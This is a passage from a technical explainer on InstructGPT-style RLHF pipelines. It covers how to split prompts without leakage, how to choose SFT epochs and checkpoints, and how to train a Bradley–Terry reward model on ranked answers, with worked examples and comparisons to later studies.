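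$$\frac{18 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1}{20} = 55\%$$

If the team splits by customer instead, the bookshop's prompts all go into either training or validation. Either way, the model has not trained on the template of any validation prompt, so its expected score is 50 per cent, which is the correct figure for new customers.

The error grows as more customers reuse templates. If the 100 prompts came from ten customers with ten similar prompts each, almost every validation prompt in a random split would have a near-copy in the training data. The score would be close to 100 per cent, but a new customer would still get a good answer only half the time. InstructGPT's customers averaged 7.5 prompts each in the reward-modelling data, so a random split could have caused a serious error there. A random split is still a reasonable measure of how well the model will handle further requests from existing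 customers.

Prompts still need deduplication when they are split by customer, because different customers can copy the same text. Ouyang and colleagues give invented but realistic example prompts, two of which open with the same description of a helpful, creative, clever and very friendly assistant. One continues with a request to cancel a subscription, and the other with someone feeling down. If two customers had sent these prompts, a split by customer could put them in different sets, but a search for shared openings would find them.

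The labellers' prompts carry a different risk. When a labeller wrote an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers turned it into several prompts, each leaving a different example unanswered. With five tweets, one prompt might ask for the sentiment of the first and show the answers for the other four, while another asks about the second and shows the answer for the first. If one is in training and the other in validation, the training prompt contains the answer to the validation prompt. Ouyang and colleagues explain how they split customers' prompts, but not whether they kept all versions of a labeller's instruction together. If they did not, scores on the SFT validation set would be too high.

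A team can avoid these leaks by doing the work in the following order:

1. Record which organisation sent each prompt.
2. Remove near-duplicates from the whole collection, and cap the number of prompts per organisation.
3. Assign whole organisations at random to training, validation or test. About 400 organisations are enough for a margin of 5 points even if each one's prompts all give the same result, and 1,600 are enough for 2.5 points.
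4. Divide the training organisations among the stages. Dividing individual prompts instead could give the reward model "new" prompts that are near-copies of ones in the SFT data.
5. Only then create variants, write demonstrations and sample answers, so that everything made from a prompt stays in the same set as the prompt.

Labellers' prompts have no organisation, so the original instruction can take its place.

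### Whether InstructGPT's stages shared prompts

Ouyang and colleagues do not say in their description of the data that each stage of InstructGPT used separate prompts, although people often describe it that way. They write that they produced "three different datasets", which could still have prompts in common. Their rule about users separates training from validation and testing, so they could have followed it and still used the same training prompts for the reward model and PPO.

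Assuming that no prompt appears twice within a set, the dataset sizes limit how much the stages could have shared. The SFT and reward-model training sets could have had at most 6,623 labellers' prompts and 1,430 customers' prompts in common, so at least about 76 per cent of the reward model's training prompts were absent from the SFT training set. By the same reasoning, at least 95 per cent of the PPO training prompts were absent from the SFT training set.

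The limit on overlap is much looser between reward modelling and PPO, where up to 85 per cent of the PPO prompts could also have been in the reward model's training set. The two validation sets have almost the same number of customers, 515 and 513, which suggests that they may have come from largely the same people, though not necessarily with the same prompts. The published recipe is therefore a clear precedent for training the reward model mostly on new prompts, but not for keeping PPO's prompts separate from the reward model's. Testing whether new prompts improve the result would require experiments that vary only that.

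### Divisions in later projects

Several later projects cite InstructGPT as a precedent for how they split their data. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system for testing training methods cheaply, using language models in place of human judges. They split 42,000 instructions from the existing Alpaca dataset into 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 for comparisons, 20,000 without labels for methods such as PPO, and 2,000 for validation. They say they chose this ratio because it is similar to InstructGPT's, but the resemblance is loose. InstructGPT had 2.6 times as many prompts for reward modelling as for supervised fine-tuning, while AlpacaFarm had equal numbers.

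Their experiments compare training methods rather than divisions of the data, but they include a model fine-tuned on the 10,000 SFT examples and one fine-tuned on all 52,000 examples in Alpaca. Human judges preferred the 10,000-example model to an OpenAI model 44.3 per cent of the time, and the 52,000-example model 40.7 per cent of the time. Simulated judges ranked the two in the opposite order, at 36.7 and 39.2 per cent. When the 10,000-example model was trained further with PPO on human feedback, it reached 55.1 per cent with human judges. These results suggest that Dubois and colleagues lost little by holding back most of the data from supervised fine-tuning, but they do not show how best to divide the rest.

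In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a version of PPO that treats groups of tokens as single actions. They split each dataset of comparisons into 20 per cent for supervised fine-tuning, 40 per cent for the reward model and 40 per cent for PPO, and used the preferred answers as demonstrations for fine-tuning. For programming problems, they had no comparisons and needed no reward model, so they used 80 per cent of the data for reinforcement learning.

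| Project | SFT | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| Dubois and colleagues | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Chai and colleagues | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Chai and colleagues drew the data for both models from one source to prevent a "distribution gap", a mismatch between the kinds of text that the two models learn from. This does not explain the 20/40/40 ratio. They also say that they were following InstructGPT, but its two stages had very different prompts. They mainly compare ordinary PPO with their own version, using the same division for both, which is fair to the two methods but cannot show whether another division would have worked better. They do not say whether they divided prompts or individual comparisons. If a prompt has several comparisons, dividing the comparisons can put the same prompt into all three stages.

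The ratio may have come from the software they used. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft package that runs all three InstructGPT steps. The package can blend several datasets and then split the mixture across the stages, but the paper does not give or test any particular proportions. Blending first gives each stage a similar mix of prompts, so the reward model is more likely to have trained on the kinds of prompts PPO uses. InstructGPT's own stages did not share a similar mix, although the paper presents the package as a close replica of InstructGPT's procedure.

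In the more recent *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate tasks for each stage. They trained a model to improve the software that surrounds an AI agent, using records of the agent's failures at online shopping, household tasks in a text-based world and database queries. They divided the tasks before collecting any records, so each failure record and proposed repair stayed in the same set as its task. They used 9,071 tasks for supervised fine-tuning, 8,772 for reinforcement learning, 299 for choosing a checkpoint and 1,300 for the final test.

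The two stages had nearly equal numbers of tasks but different amounts of training data. For supervised fine-tuning, Shao and colleagues had a stronger model propose repairs and kept only those that ran properly and did not lower the agent's score, which left 877 demonstrations. Reinforcement learning used about 1,500 sets of failure records, with eight new repairs sampled each time a set came up in training.

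Shao and colleagues give no reason for using different tasks in the two stages, and they report no run in which the stages shared tasks. The agent succeeded at 46.4 per cent of tasks with help from the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, and at 53.6 per cent with help from the model after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage changed both the tasks and the training method, so it is unclear whether the new tasks contributed to the improvement.

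## How long to fine-tune and which checkpoint to pass on

How many times a model should train on the demonstrations, and which checkpoint to keep, depend on what happens to the model next. It should write the best answers it can if it goes straight to users, but it also needs room to improve if it goes on to reinforcement learning.

### InstructGPT's settings

For a single demonstration, the supervised loss is

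$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is token number *t* of the labeller's answer, *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the tokens before it, and *T* is the answer's length. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11, or 2.41. Training lowers the average loss over the training demonstrations. Validation loss is the same quantity measured on demonstrations outside the training set.

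Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The 1.3B and 6B models processed 32 demonstrations per update and the 175B model processed 8, for totals of about 6,400 and 25,500 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value. The researchers also used dropout of 0.2, which makes memorising harder by switching off a random fifth of certain values inside the network at each update. They tried seven learning rates for each of the two smaller models and five for the largest, and also searched over the number of epochs.

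The InstructGPT researchers trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, even though validation loss started getting worse after one. That normally means a model is memorising its training data and training should stop, but further training improved both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings. The researchers therefore chose their final SFT models by reward-model score on validation prompts, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

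### Why the loss can rise while answers improve

Validation loss depends on the probability of one particular answer, but most requests have many good answers. Suppose that at some point in an answer there are two good next words, A and B, and one bad one. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next word | After 1 epoch | After 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B (good) | 0.35 | 0.08 |
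| C (bad) | 0.20 | 0.02 |

If labellers write A and B equally often, the average loss at this point rises from 0.92 to 1.32, because the low probability of B is heavily penalised. But the chance of generating the bad word falls from 20 to 2 per cent. In an answer with ten such choices, the chance of avoiding every bad word rises from 11 to 82 per cent.

The later model is overconfident about A, but a user who reads one answer may never notice. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier during generation, provides some of this benefit without more training. Longer training may therefore have improved InstructGPT's answers partly by concentrating probability on a few good continuations, not only by teaching the model more about the tasks.

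The loss also doesn't capture the effect of the model's own mistakes, because it measures each prediction after the labeller's words, whereas a model in use continues from its own text. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, cites a similar 2024 finding by Caccia and colleagues that predicting an expert's actions better need not improve an agent's performance when it acts for itself.

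Recent measurements confirm that validation loss is a poor guide, though the differences are small. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took 60 completed training runs on maths problems, chose one checkpoint from each using about 300 validation examples, and tested their choices on separate problems. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 percentage points, but it beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Twelve new runs on common-sense questions gave a similar result, with gains of 1.05 points over validation loss and 0.09 over the last checkpoint.

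In those experiments, choosing a checkpoint by loss gave worse results than making no selection. The number of validation examples also mattered. Choosing by accuracy on only 32 examples lost 0.32 points on maths and 0.87 on common sense. The runs had fixed lengths of at most 756 updates, so they do not show how long a run should be.

### The circle between the first two stages

Choosing a supervised model by reward-model score makes the first two stages depend on each other. The reward model is trained on rankings of answers generated by supervised models, and its scores then determine which supervised model to keep. A new project has no reward model when its first supervised run ends, so it cannot use InstructGPT's selection rule yet.

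The practical solution is to start with provisional versions of the supervised model and the reward model. The team trains a first supervised model, has people read samples from a few checkpoints, and keeps the checkpoint they like best. Labellers rank answers from that checkpoint, and the team trains a first reward model on the rankings. In the second round, the team trains a new supervised model and uses the reward model to score its checkpoints. Labellers then rank new answers from the highest-scoring checkpoint, and the team trains a better reward model on those rankings.

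OpenAI also used provisional models in the project, collecting customers' prompts through early InstructGPT models that had only supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues do not give the exact order in which they trained reward models and selected SFT checkpoints.

A reward model trained only on answers from early checkpoints may misjudge the style of later ones, so it helps to include answers from several checkpoints in the first rankings, say after 1, 4 and 16 epochs. Choosing among ten checkpoints gives much less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than 256,000 episodes of PPO. But even a small error can change which of two nearly equal checkpoints scores higher, so people should compare the top few directly.

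OpenAI also used its reward model to choose checkpoints for two comparison models, made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks written as instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts, and OpenAI used the reward model to choose between their results. This made the comparisons with PPO fairer, because the baselines were also chosen using the reward model that PPO trained against.

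### The separate starting model for PPO

PPO started from a two-epoch model, which is easy to miss because the main text of the InstructGPT paper says only that the researchers fine-tuned "the SFT model" with PPO. That phrase seems to refer to the 16-epoch baseline described a few paragraphs earlier, but an appendix gives the settings of the separate two-epoch run, which started again from GPT-3.

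| | SFT baseline | Starting model for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 16 | 2 |
| Pretraining data mixed in | None reported | 10% |
| Learning rate, 1.3B | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate, 6B | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate, 175B | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Basis for the final choice | Reward-model score | Learning rate by validation loss |

Ouyang and colleagues rejected validation loss as a way to choose a finished SFT model, but they still used it to prepare the starting model for PPO. For that model, they picked learning rates that gave low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text.

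The InstructGPT paper also compares starting models directly by running PPO from several of them and collecting human ratings of the results. These models had one or two epochs of supervised training and 0, 10 or 50 per cent pretraining data. PPO did not seem sensitive to the exact choice, and only the 10 per cent mix stood out. The paper reports no PPO run from the 16-epoch model, so it is evidence that long training can improve a supervised model's answers, but not that the resulting model is a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

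The SFT baseline and the PPO model were fine-tuned from GPT-3 along separate branches, so the difference the paper reports between them is not simply the effect of adding PPO to the baseline.

### When a higher SFT score leads to a worse final model

More recent studies have tested what InstructGPT left open. In the largest, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B on worked maths solutions, varying the number and kind of examples and the number of epochs. They then trained each model with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

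SFT scores only roughly predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning, explaining 43 per cent of the variation for Llama. Training for eight epochs on the same data gave a better SFT score than training for two, but a visibly worse final model. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs, while its final accuracy levelled off after two. Training on the shortest solutions also gave quick early gains but a weaker final model.

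In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. The results are evidence against heavy repetition, but they do not support a rule of stopping after one epoch.

Kang and colleagues proposed two better predictors. One is validation loss, and the other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. If a model produces *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them are correct, the estimate for any *k* up to *n* is

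$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 4 correct answers out of 256, Pass@1 is 1.6 per cent and Pass@64 is 69 per cent.

Pass@64 matters for GRPO because GRPO learns by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while another solves every problem half of the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50 per cent, but their Pass@64 scores are 50 and almost 100 per cent. GRPO can't learn from the first model's answers, because they are all right or all wrong for any given problem. The second model gives both correct and incorrect answers to every problem, so GRPO can make the correct ones more likely.

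The table shows how well each measure predicted final performance when the researchers varied the number of examples and epochs. Rank correlation is 1 if a measure puts the models in exactly the right order. *R*² is the share of variation in final performance that a fitted line predicts for models left out of the fit.

| Model and measure | SFT Pass@1 | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
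| Llama, rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, *R*² | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, *R*² | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

These correlations come from 16 Llama models and 10 Mistral models, and the *R*² values for Mistral varied widely depending on which models were included in the fit. Validation loss works only for comparing candidates trained on the same dataset, since a model trained on different data may have a higher loss simply because its solutions have a different style. Pass@64 also worked well across datasets, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

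The usefulness of validation loss here is consistent with InstructGPT's finding, because Ouyang and colleagues were judging the SFT model's current answers, while Kang and colleagues wanted to know how good the answers could become with reinforcement learning. The overconfident model in the earlier example writes better answers before reinforcement learning, but it rarely tries B, so there are fewer chances during training to find the cases where B is better.

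Two studies of AI agents compared checkpoints from a single supervised run. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a 7B vision-language model to navigate between the screens of a simulated app, starting reinforcement learning from the checkpoint after each of one to five supervised epochs. The one-epoch model began with a lower reward but learned faster and ended with the highest. These are rewards during training, which are weaker evidence than success on new tasks.

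*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) tried starting reinforcement learning from checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16 of a 30B model's supervised training. The paper recommends a checkpoint from the middle, after the model has learned to use tools but before it has picked up too many errors from the demonstrations. Starting from the 16-epoch checkpoint amplified those errors, and training collapsed. The best number of epochs varies between projects, partly because an epoch can be a few hundred updates in one and many thousands in another.

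### Changing the loss as well as the length

A training loss can also produce a high SFT score but a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a range of loss functions, then gave them all the same GRPO training. Across 19 models, the ranking changed considerably after GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, the best SFT score came from TopLogP, a loss that trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, but the model trained with it was the worst after GRPO.

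Pass@*k* with a large *k* did not always preserve the ranking either, which limits Kang and colleagues' proposal. They tested their predictors on models that differed in data and training length, and the predictors may be less reliable for models trained with different losses.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to a mismatch between the two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to continue text that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. A demonstration may take a step that works only because its author knows how to finish, and a model that copies the step may be unable to. Their method, PEAR, therefore gives each token's loss a weight that depends on the rest of the demonstration:

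$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>β</sub> is the model that wrote the demonstration, and γ, set to 0.999, slightly reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. If 20 tokens remain and each is 5 per cent less likely under π<sub>θ</sub> than under π<sub>β</sub>, the weight is about 0.35. The method also limits extreme values to keep training stable.

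After GRPO, Qwen3-4B averaged 43 per cent accuracy on maths benchmarks with PEAR and 39 per cent with ordinary SFT. Qwen3-8B averaged 41 per cent with PEAR and 35 per cent with ordinary SFT. Before GRPO, PEAR models did not always beat ordinary SFT models, so a team choosing by SFT score might have discarded them. PEAR's formula needs the token probabilities of whoever wrote the demonstrations, and InstructGPT's were written by people, who have none. Zhang and colleagues had some success using substitute models for the true author, but in their tests that author was another language model.

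More varied demonstrations may be an alternative to more epochs. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised models trained on one answer per maths problem with models trained on several different answers. With about 138,000 answers in total, as many as reinforcement learning had used, the supervised model did about as well as the reinforcement-learning model on tasks outside maths. The study did not apply the two methods in sequence, but it suggests that narrow data causes some of the harm that people attribute to supervised fine-tuning itself.

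### How far the evidence applies to a learned reward model

Kang and colleagues, the two agent studies, and Zhang and colleagues in their main experiments all used verifiable rewards. A program checked whether an answer was correct or, for the simulated app, whether the model had clicked in the right place. InstructGPT used a learned reward model, which could change how much the starting checkpoint matters.

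A learned reward model, unlike a right-or-wrong check, gives almost every answer a different score, so training can favour the least bad of several poor attempts. A narrow starting model might therefore do less damage in InstructGPT's setting. But InstructGPT also uses a KL penalty, which Kang and colleagues did not. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting model throughout training, which could make a narrow model harder to broaden. The only direct evidence from InstructGPT is its small test of one and two epochs.

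In an older experiment with a learned reward model, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite extreme, no supervised fine-tuning at all. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, they normally started PPO from a 7B Chinese-language model fine-tuned for two epochs on a million examples. When they started from the pretrained model instead, PPO failed. The model lost much of its ability to produce normal language, and its answers earned lower rewards than those of the policy started from SFT. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning was indispensable to RLHF.

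That conclusion was reasonable in 2023 for a single 7B model, but later results vary by task. On one set of logic puzzles, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B reached 8.0 per cent with GRPO alone and 49.5 per cent with supervised fine-tuning first. On maths, Kang and colleagues found that the same base model did worse with several kinds of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning than with reinforcement learning alone. A likely reason is that the model could already solve many of the maths problems.

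### A procedure for choosing the checkpoint

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of checkpoint as a separate step, in which a team looks for signs of how much a model can still learn. For a pipeline like InstructGPT's, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Save checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, or at closer intervals if the dataset is large.
2. Generate answers from each checkpoint to several hundred validation prompts like those that users will send.
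3. Score the answers with the current reward model, or with human raters if there is none yet. Record validation loss as well, and Pass@64 for any tasks with checkable answers.
4. If the supervised model is the final product, keep the checkpoint with the best answers. If the last checkpoint is about as good, keep that one.
5. If reinforcement learning comes next, discard any checkpoint that has both a worse score and a higher loss than another. Keep two or three of the rest, including an early one that already follows instructions reliably.
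6. Run reinforcement learning from each of these to the end, using each one as the reference for its own KL penalty. Short trials can mislead, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best.
7. Have people compare the final models on prompts that played no part in the earlier choices.

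## Training the reward model on ranked answers

PPO needs a numerical score for each answer, but labellers only rank the answers, so the reward model is trained to produce scores from those rankings alone.

### From a language model to a single score

A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues replaced that layer with one that produces a single number. The rest of the reward model starts as a copy of a trained language model.

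The new layer produces a number at every token of the answer, but the standard recipe, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), uses only the one at the final token. The hidden state at any token reflects only the text up to that point, so only the last one covers the whole answer. The earlier numbers can differ greatly from the final one. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an answer's score was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end-of-text marker. Scores before the marker were almost always negative, so an answer cut off by a length limit before reaching it can get a misleadingly low score.

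The new layer also starts with random weights, which Huang and colleagues draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of entries in the hidden state. The score is a sum of *d* products, so without this scaling it would start out larger in a wider model.

### Deriving the loss

The Bradley–Terry model, published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, links scores to rankings. It gives each competitor a positive strength *s*, and competitor *i* beats competitor *j* with probability *s*<sub>*i*</sub>/(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*<sub>*j*</sub>). A competitor of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 with probability 3/4.

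A reward model's score *r* can be negative, so the strength is set to *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the preferred answer's strength gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y*<sub>*w*</sub> is the preferred answer and *y*<sub>*l*</sub> the rejected one. Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' actual judgements most probable. If the judgements are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. With a minus sign, each comparison contributes

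$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

to the loss. As *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, points out, the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, when the two scores are equal. A reward model with a higher average loss than that on new comparisons is doing worse than one that gives every answer the same score.

The formula has no place for ties. OpenAI's labelling page encouraged labellers to tie answers of similar quality, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs from training. Cohere kept some of them when it trained the reward model in *Command A* (2025). Its loss uses a target probability *q* for each pair:

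$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals *q*, so a reliable tie with a target of 0.5 trains the model to score both answers equally.

### A ranking of four answers

A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. If the labeller's order runs from answer 1, the best, to answer *K*, the worst, the loss for the prompt is the average over all pairs:

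$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Otherwise, a prompt with nine ranked answers, which make 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a prompt with four answers, which make six pairs.

Suppose a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.9.

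| Pair | Gap in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.201 |
| A over D | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.116 |
| B over C | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.403 |
| B over D | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.241 |
| C over D | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.437 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.295** |

The model already has the order right, but the loss is not zero, because training also widens the gaps.

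If the labeller had put B ahead of A, only the first pair would change. Its gap would become −0.8 and its loss 1.171, which would raise the mean loss to 0.428. Reversing a pair adds the size of its gap to its loss. Swapping A and D would reverse five of the six pairs and raise the mean to 1.345. The loss therefore rises much more when the labeller puts the worst answer first than when the labeller swaps two similar answers.

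For each pair, training pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. The size of the push is one minus the predicted probability of that preference, which is 0.31 for A over B. Each answer belongs to three pairs, and before the division by six, the pushes add up to +0.60 for A, +0.24 for B, −0.16 for C and −0.68 for D.

### Why shuffling the pairs caused overfitting

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

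The InstructGPT paper attributes this overfitting to the fact that each answer belongs to *K* − 1 pairs. With nine answers per prompt, one pass through the shuffled pairs can update the model on the same answer eight times and on the same prompt 36 times. After the first few updates, the model can lower its loss by memorising which answers score high, without learning what makes them good. A single pass then has much the same effect as several passes through a dataset without repeated answers.

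Pairs from one ranking are also correlated, which violates the derivation's assumption that judgements are independent. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs. Judging each pair independently would allow about 69 billion combinations of results, but nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders.

Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by treating all of a prompt's pairs as one batch element. The model scores each answer once, the loss combines all the pairs, and each answer contributes to one update per pass. This also takes less computation. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and scoring each pair separately would mean processing 72 answers instead of nine.

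The InstructGPT paper reports much better validation accuracy and loss when all the pairs from a prompt are kept in the same batch than when pairs are shuffled, but it gives no figures. It also doesn't mention whether the shuffled run made the same number of updates. With 64 prompts per batch, one pass through the 33,207 prompts takes about 519 updates. With 64 shuffled pairs per batch, it would take between about 3,100 and 18,700, depending on how many answers the labellers ranked per prompt. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from making fewer updates. Shuffling the pairs but keeping the same number in each batch would have been a cleaner comparison.

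### Keeping a prompt's pairs on one side of the split

The same overlap can spoil an evaluation split. Suppose a team holds out a random tenth of a dataset of comparison pairs. If A over B and B over C are in the training set and A over C is held out, a model that has memorised the first two scores A above B and B above C. It will therefore get A over C right in validation, regardless of what it has learned about quality.

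In a ranking of nine answers, 28 of the 36 pairs have at least one other answer between them. For each of these pairs, the training part has at least an 81 per cent chance of containing two comparisons that together imply the result. All pairs that share a prompt should therefore go on the same side of the split. Assigning whole customers or organisations to one side normally ensures this.

Splitting data by user can still put the same prompt in both the training and validation sets if different people receive it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, split their data so that no user's preferences appeared in both sets. But in one of their two datasets, about 2 per cent of prompts came from a prepared list, so several users could get the same one. A team with similar data can avoid this overlap by grouping users who share a prompt before splitting, or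 by leaving shared prompts out of validation.

### InstructGPT's settings and the zero of the scale

Ouyang and colleagues trained one 6B reward model and used it for policies of all three sizes. A 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and PPO needed much more compute with it. They trained the 6B model for one epoch with 64 prompts per batch. A batch contained at most 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons, when every prompt had nine answers. The learning rate began at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to a tenth of that. Changing it by up to 50 per cent made little difference, but extra epochs quickly made the validation loss worse.

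The trained reward model's scores have no natural zero because the loss depends only on the differences between them. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves the loss unchanged. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to every score so that the labellers' demonstrations had a mean score of 0.

A constant shift doesn't change which policy is best, because every answer gains or loses the same amount. It makes scores easier to interpret, since a positive score now means that an answer scores above the average demonstration. A known zero also helps if a team wants to add a fixed reward by hand, such as a penalty for answers that never end. However, the shift doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. The training loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding 2 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged.

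Changing the spread of the scores has more effect, because it alters the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. In *A Long Way to Go*, a study of why RLHF makes answers longer, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) subtracted a running mean from the scores and divided by a running standard deviation. On a question-answering dataset, the policy's answers averaged 128 tokens, compared with 230 under ordinary PPO, and simulated judges found them about as good. On two other datasets, the judges preferred the answers from ordinary PPO.

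### The evidence on the number of epochs

OpenAI's researchers trained the SFT model for 16 epochs despite its rising validation loss, but they trained the reward model for only one. The difference makes sense because PPO uses the reward model's scores directly, whereas users never see the SFT model's probabilities. If overfitting triples all the gaps between scores, the effect on PPO is the same as dividing the KL coefficient β by three.

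Many later projects adopted the one-epoch rule without testing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends training for only one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because they are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", and did the same with its other single-score models to keep the comparison fair. It trained its generative reward models, which express a judgement in text, for three epochs.

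*Command A* reports that Cohere's models showed heavy memorisation and a "catastrophic collapse" in performance on a second pass through the same data. Cohere therefore trained in two stages, first for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

Verhoeven and colleagues measured a milder decline. They trained 1B-parameter reward models on two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, and got the best validation loss and accuracy after one epoch. After three epochs, accuracy had fallen from 65 to 63 per cent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 per cent on Community Alignment. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as would happen if the models had memorised pairs from the previous one.

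Singhal and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant fall in accuracy on held-out data when they trained reward models for five epochs to study how scores change during training. They give no figures for this. For PPO, they instead used reward models trained until accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *REWARDBENCH 2*, varying the number of epochs and the learning rate together. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The table gives average scores in per cent.

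| Starting model and preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Skywork data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tülu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

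On the Tülu data, a second epoch raised the score by about 3 points at the two lower learning rates and lowered it by almost 3 points at the highest. The gains in the last two rows are too small to mean much, since two of the researchers' one-epoch runs with identical settings differed by about a point. A third epoch never improved the score further.

Malik and colleagues also note that eight of the eighteen best models in their comparison had trained for two epochs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because after the first experiments they tried only one and two epochs. About half of the best models would therefore have trained for two even if the choice made no difference.

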